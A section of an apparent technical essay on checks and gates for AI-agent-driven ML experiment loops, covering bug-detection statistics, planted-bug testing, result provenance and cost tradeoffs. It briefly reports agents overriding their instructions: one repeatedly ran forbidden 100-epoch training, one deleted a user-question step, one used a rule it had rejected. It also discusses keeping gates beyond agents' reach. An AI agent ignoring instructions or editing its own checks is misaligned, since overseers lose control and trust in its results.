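Let p be the share of pipelines with a bug, d the share of those bugs that a check catches, and a the share of healthy pipelines that it wrongly flags. After a pass, the probability that the pipeline still has a bug is

risk = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

No study has measured what share of pipelines are faulty, so we assume 10 per cent. On models that Gwardys had not used for tuning, the one-batch checks flagged 83 per cent of the versions with planted bugs and 6 per cent of the originals. (The 78 per cent quoted earlier excludes models that the checks flagged even without a planted bug.) The second row below uses the 18 real errors from TrainCheck's public collection, of which the checks could reach only 3.

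| Share of bugs caught | Faulty pipelines that pass, out of 100 | Healthy pipelines that pass, out of 900 | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 per cent | 17 | 846 | 2 per cent |
| 3 of 18 | 83 | 846 | 9 per cent |

The same pass can therefore cut the risk by four fifths or hardly at all, depending on which bugs people really write.

Even 3 out of 18 is generous, because Gwardys could reproduce only two of the three, and the library gave both a warning, not a failure. A gate that stops only on failures would have let them through, but one that stops on any warning would halt 23 per cent of healthy models. Gwardys's results suggest it is better to compare each report with the one for the previous version of the model and stop only if something has got worse. This rule caught 90 per cent of the planted bugs in the unseen models and flagged none of 190 models in which Gwardys had made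 a harmless change.

A failed check does not prove there is a bug either. With the figures in the first row, the check flags 83 faulty pipelines and 54 healthy ones, so about 61 per cent of its alarms are right. With the figures in the second row, only about 24 per cent are right. False alarms also accumulate across checks. Ten independent checks that each flag 1 per cent of healthy runs will together stop 9.6 per cent of healthy runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

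Adding checks of the same kind helps less than it might seem to, for the same reason that adding a second, similar scorer does. On the 103 models that Gwardys used for tuning, the original torchtest caught 44 per cent of planted bugs and the training monitor caught 43 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 32 per cent of the bugs (0.56 × 0.57), so together they would catch 68 per cent.

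Both tools catch the same kinds of bug. Each detects about four fifths of the bugs that stop part of the network from learning, but almost none of those that mix examples within a batch or make the model ignore its attention mask. Adding up Gwardys's figures for each kind of bug shows that together the tools catch between 46 and 57 per cent. A third tool that monitors gradients would add little, but a check on the data or the scorer could find bugs that both tools miss.

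### Testing and protecting the gates

A gate that never fails may have nothing to find, or it may be broken. To find out which, somebody adds a known bug to a copy of the pipeline, runs the gates and notes which one fails. The test changes should include at least one bug for each stage and a harmless change that ought to pass. A small number of bugs is weak evidence. If the gates catch 10 planted bugs out of 10, their true detection rate for such bugs could still be as low as 69 per cent. With 30 out of 30, the lower limit rises to 88 per cent.

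Real bugs that got past the gates make the best material, since invented ones are often unrealistic. *NOVA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that does something similar automatically. The system redesigns the models that choose advertisements, and a language model reviews each design against written rules before training. The rules target designs that run without error but break the model's logic, for example by leaking the answer. When a trained model's score doesn't fit the intended change, the system may inspect the code. It turns every error it confirms into a rule for all later rounds.

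Gates can also fail to return a verdict. Amazon's team first had one agent describe bugs and another fix them, but the reviewing agent returned malformed output 14 times in a row. A loop should treat a missing verdict as a failure so that a broken gate doesn't let everything through.

The agent under test should not be able to edit the gates, their thresholds or their expected answers. Write access can be a problem even when an agent has no score to gain from an edit. The developer in the O'Reilly article also asked agents to improve 15 sets of instructions for a coding assistant, and one agent deleted a step that asked the user a question, apparently because nothing explained what the step was for. LinkedIn's agents may propose repairs to the code that runs their experiments, but each repair goes through code review and integration tests.

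### Tracing and withdrawing results

When someone finds a bug, the team needs to know which results depend on it. For every trial, the loop should record the versions of the code, data, scorer, gates and libraries, along with the seed, the machine and the earlier candidate the trial started from. The recorded code must be the version that ran. At Amazon, an agent called the Code Fixer rewrites each training script just before it runs, so saving the script the research agent proposed would record the wrong version.

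Several recent systems keep much of this information. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for recommendation models at Meta that stores a file for each experiment with its code version, job numbers, validation results and conclusions. The loop in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) also keeps every code change and labels each failure. Outsiders need these records too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers, because an automated auditor found more faults when it had them.

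The amount of work to repeat depends on where the bug was. Suppose a faulty scorer was used for trials 201 to 350 of a 500-trial search. If the loop saved its predictions, the team can rescore those 150 trials in minutes with a correct scorer. The scores of the last 150 trials are correct, but the search chose their settings partly from wrong scores, so it may have missed a better region. The team can keep those scores but should withdraw any claim that the search found the best settings. A bug in the training code would take more work to fix, because the team would have to retrain the 150 models and every later candidate that inherited the code.

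Withdrawn results should stay in the record with a mark and a reason, but the agent must not keep building on them. A written note may not be enough to prevent this. One of Amazon's agents tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions prohibited this because it caused overfitting. In *the machine in the lab*, Meiklejohn describes a software developer who discarded two polished notebooks of research by an agent on how to recognize songs at live concerts. The central claim of one had failed on held-out data. In the other, the agent explicitly rejected a rule for cutting recordings into 90-second segments, then used that rule in the notebook's first program. It is safer for the loop's own code to filter out withdrawn results and block rejected settings.

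### How industry practice compares

Many of these gates are older than research agents. In 2017, *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, listed 28 tests for Google's machine-learning products, including a comparison with a very simple model, a record of the exact code behind each model, and an automated test of the whole pipeline. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest total among four areas: data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team without data tests therefore scored zero however well it tested its models, which is sensible because similar checks add little to one another.

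When Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams, no single test was used by more than 80 per cent of them, and tests of the whole pipeline were much less common than most. One reason was that training often consisted of improvised scripts and manual steps. That reason is weaker for a research loop, which has to automate those steps anyway. Some of the advice in their rubric is now too weak, however. They praise a test that trains a model for one step on random data, which does find many mistakes in calling a library. But Gwardys's one-step test caught none of the silent bugs planted in the unseen models.

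*Why Logging Isn't Enough* (Venkatesh, 2026), a PyTorch conference talk, describes how the self-driving company Wayve sorts its tests by how long they take. Quick unit tests block obvious mistakes before they reach the shared code. Integration tests then check how components work together, and the slowest tests resemble real training but may finish too late to stop a change. Wayve also cancels any training job that makes no progress for an hour. It regularly retrains a trusted baseline and links the results to the code's history. If the baseline gets worse after 64 changes, repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range will find the responsible change in six runs. The slides don't include figures on how many faults the tests catch or miss.

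The newer agent systems differ in how much they leave to a language model. Meta's system uses ordinary scripts to decide whether an experiment may move to the next stage. In its interactive mode, a person also approves the idea, the code, the training job and the results, but the autonomous mode skips all four approvals. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that writes whole papers and pairs the agent's own assessment with fixed checks that the expected outputs exist. These checks would catch an unfinished experiment, but not wrong numbers in a complete set of files.

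### When gates cost more than they save

The main objection to gates is that they slow exploration, which is partly valid for experiments that need little compute. Amazon's team ran two research loops whose costs per experiment differed by a factor of about 760. In the first, an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, and crashes, timeouts and other failures spoiled 18 per cent of experiments. One bug left a job meant for eight GPUs running on a single GPU for more than 10 hours. The team then added the Code Fixer, which corrected 14 bugs the first time it ran, including two in the code for evaluation and metrics. In the second loop, an experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU, and the team let experiments fail and automatically undid the changes that had caused the failures.

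Chandran and colleagues conclude that resource-intensive loops should prevent failures and less intensive ones should react to them, though they acknowledge that this rule is based on only two systems. The rule works for bugs that crash a run or lower its score, but an automatic undo will not remove a bug that raises the score. Both of Amazon's loops used an evaluator that the agent could not change, which guarded against part of this problem.

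A rough calculation can show which checks save more compute than they use. The baseline and known-answer runs take 10 GPU-hours. If 10 per cent of pipelines are faulty and these runs catch half of the faults, they have a 5 per cent chance of preventing a wasted search. With one-hour trials, that saves an average of 25 GPU-hours for a 500-trial search but only one for a 20-trial search. The runs break even at 200 trials. This counts only compute, so a smaller search may still justify the runs if its conclusion matters.

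A low-compute exploratory search can therefore skip the reproduced baseline, the known-answer runs, most of the training invariants and all the gates after the search. It should keep the score alarms and the checks on data splits, the model, the scorer and the response to settings. Together, these take less than one GPU-hour. Google's guide likewise warns against demanding complete certainty before adopting a change. But a result from such a search should pass the skipped gates before anyone publishes it or starts a long search from it.
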